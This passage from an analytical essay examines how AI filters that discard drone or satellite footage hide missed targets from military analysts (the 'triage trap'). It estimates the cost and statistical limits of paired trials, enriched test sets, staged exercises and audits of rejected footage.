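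Talbert argues that the problem with filters is what he calls the triage trap, not automation bias. In the triage trap, the software removes the alternatives before a commander sees them. In automation bias, the commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Because commanders can't question what they never see, teaching them to be sceptical helps with automation bias but not with the triage trap.

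Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets and its own uncertainty. He also suggests hiding the software's confidence until the analyst has made a first judgement, and having different people find the target and authorise the strike. These last two measures apply to targets already on the screen, so they wouldn't recover anything a filter had discarded. He still thinks AI can improve judgement when people use it well, and that defence against missiles may have to run at machine speed.

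Both positions can be right, because they describe different designs. In reduced reading, someone still looks at the low-scoring footage, and automation bias affects how carefully they look. If the system removes that footage from reading altogether, analysts never see it, however careful they are. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organisations. By that division, removal is a choice by designers and organisations, so an agency can't correct it by training its analysts.

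Other writers compare medical and military AI more broadly. *From Military to Healthcare* (2023) argues in the opposite direction from Pierson, proposing that hospitals draw on military ethical guidelines when they use generative AI. It finds that the two fields share priorities, such as supporting human decisions instead of replacing them, but an agency can't use shared principles to estimate how many targets its filter will miss. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one type of military system do not always apply to another. Success with one type of system, such as a mammography classifier, may not carry over to another either.

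### The size of a paired trial

A military version of AITIC would directly measure how many targets a filter discards. Two analysts would watch every clip without software, and two others would watch only the clips the filter flagged. The testers would then count the targets that the first pair found in the clips the filter had discarded.

Such a trial would need far more viewing than AITIC because targets are much rarer. The table assumes that one clip in 10,000 contains a target and that each reading takes one minute in both trials.

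| | AITIC, standard reading | Military trial |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 198 found | 200 present |
| Items per true case | 158 | 10,000 |
| Items | 31,301 | 2,000,000 |
| Readings by two people | 62,602 | 4,000,000 |
| Hours of reading | about 1,040 | about 67,000 |

If each clip lasts a minute, 46 drones filming around the clock would take a month to collect the footage. Having a pair of analysts watch every clip would occupy 37 analysts for a year, at 1,800 working hours each. If the filter flagged 5% of the clips, the second pair would add only about 3,300 hours. This is a lot of work, but possible for an agency with more than 15,000 GEOINT professionals.

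Even if the filter missed none of the 200 targets, the trial could only rule out, with 95% confidence, miss rates above 1.5%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)²⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% when m is 1.5%. By the rule of three, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of targets, so lowering it to 0.5% would take 600 targets, 6 million clips and 200,000 hours.

The doubt is greater for any single condition. If 20 of the 200 targets were in snow and the filter found them all, it might still miss up to 14% of targets in snow.

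The analysts would also overlook some of the 200 targets, especially because targets would be so rare. Two analysts who each missed 30% of the targets would together miss 9% if their misses were independent, and more if they tended to overlook the same ones. As in AITIC, a target that neither workflow found would not count as a miss for either.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Agencies could test a filter with much less viewing, but each shortcut makes the test less complete. For example, testers could build an enriched set by putting 200 known targets among 2,000 clips. Two analysts could watch the whole set in 67 hours, a thousandth of the time the full trial would take, and testers could run new versions of the software on it in minutes. But the set would contain only targets that someone had already found. If analysts and software overlook the same camouflaged vehicles, those vehicles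 never get into the test. Analysts also suspect targets more readily when targets are common, so their results wouldn't show how they perform on ordinary footage.

A staged exercise avoids the first problem because its organisers know about every vehicle, including any that nobody finds. They can also have role-players act as civilians near a target, and test the analysts and software together. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (2024), a session at a conference on responsible military AI, noted that people have discussed testing algorithms at length but have said less about testing human-machine teams. The weakness of an exercise is that the organisers choose the vehicles, the terrain and the tricks, and a real opponent may choose differently. The analysts also know there are targets to find.

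Random samples of discarded footage show what the filter misses in actual use against the real enemy, but the misses are hard to find. Suppose the filter flags 5% of the 2 million clips and catches 180 of the 200 targets. The other 20 are among the 1.9 million discarded clips. An auditor who spent about 1,700 hours watching a random 100,000 of those would find one target on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

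To rule out 20 or more misses with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to watch about 265,000 discarded clips and find no targets. This would take 4,400 hours, a fifteenth of the time needed for the paired trial. But even a filter with only five misses would fail this test slightly more than half the time, because the sample would probably include at least one of them.

The auditor could find more misses per hour by concentrating on clips that scored just below the threshold. That would work for borderline cases, but a well-camouflaged vehicle may score close to zero. The auditor may also overlook targets this rare. Testers could measure this by adding clips with known targets, although the extra targets might make the auditor more alert than usual.

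An agency can sample the footage its filter rejects only if it keeps that footage. If satellites filtered images in orbit, they would have to send down a random share of the rejected images, which would use some of the bandwidth the filter was supposed to save.
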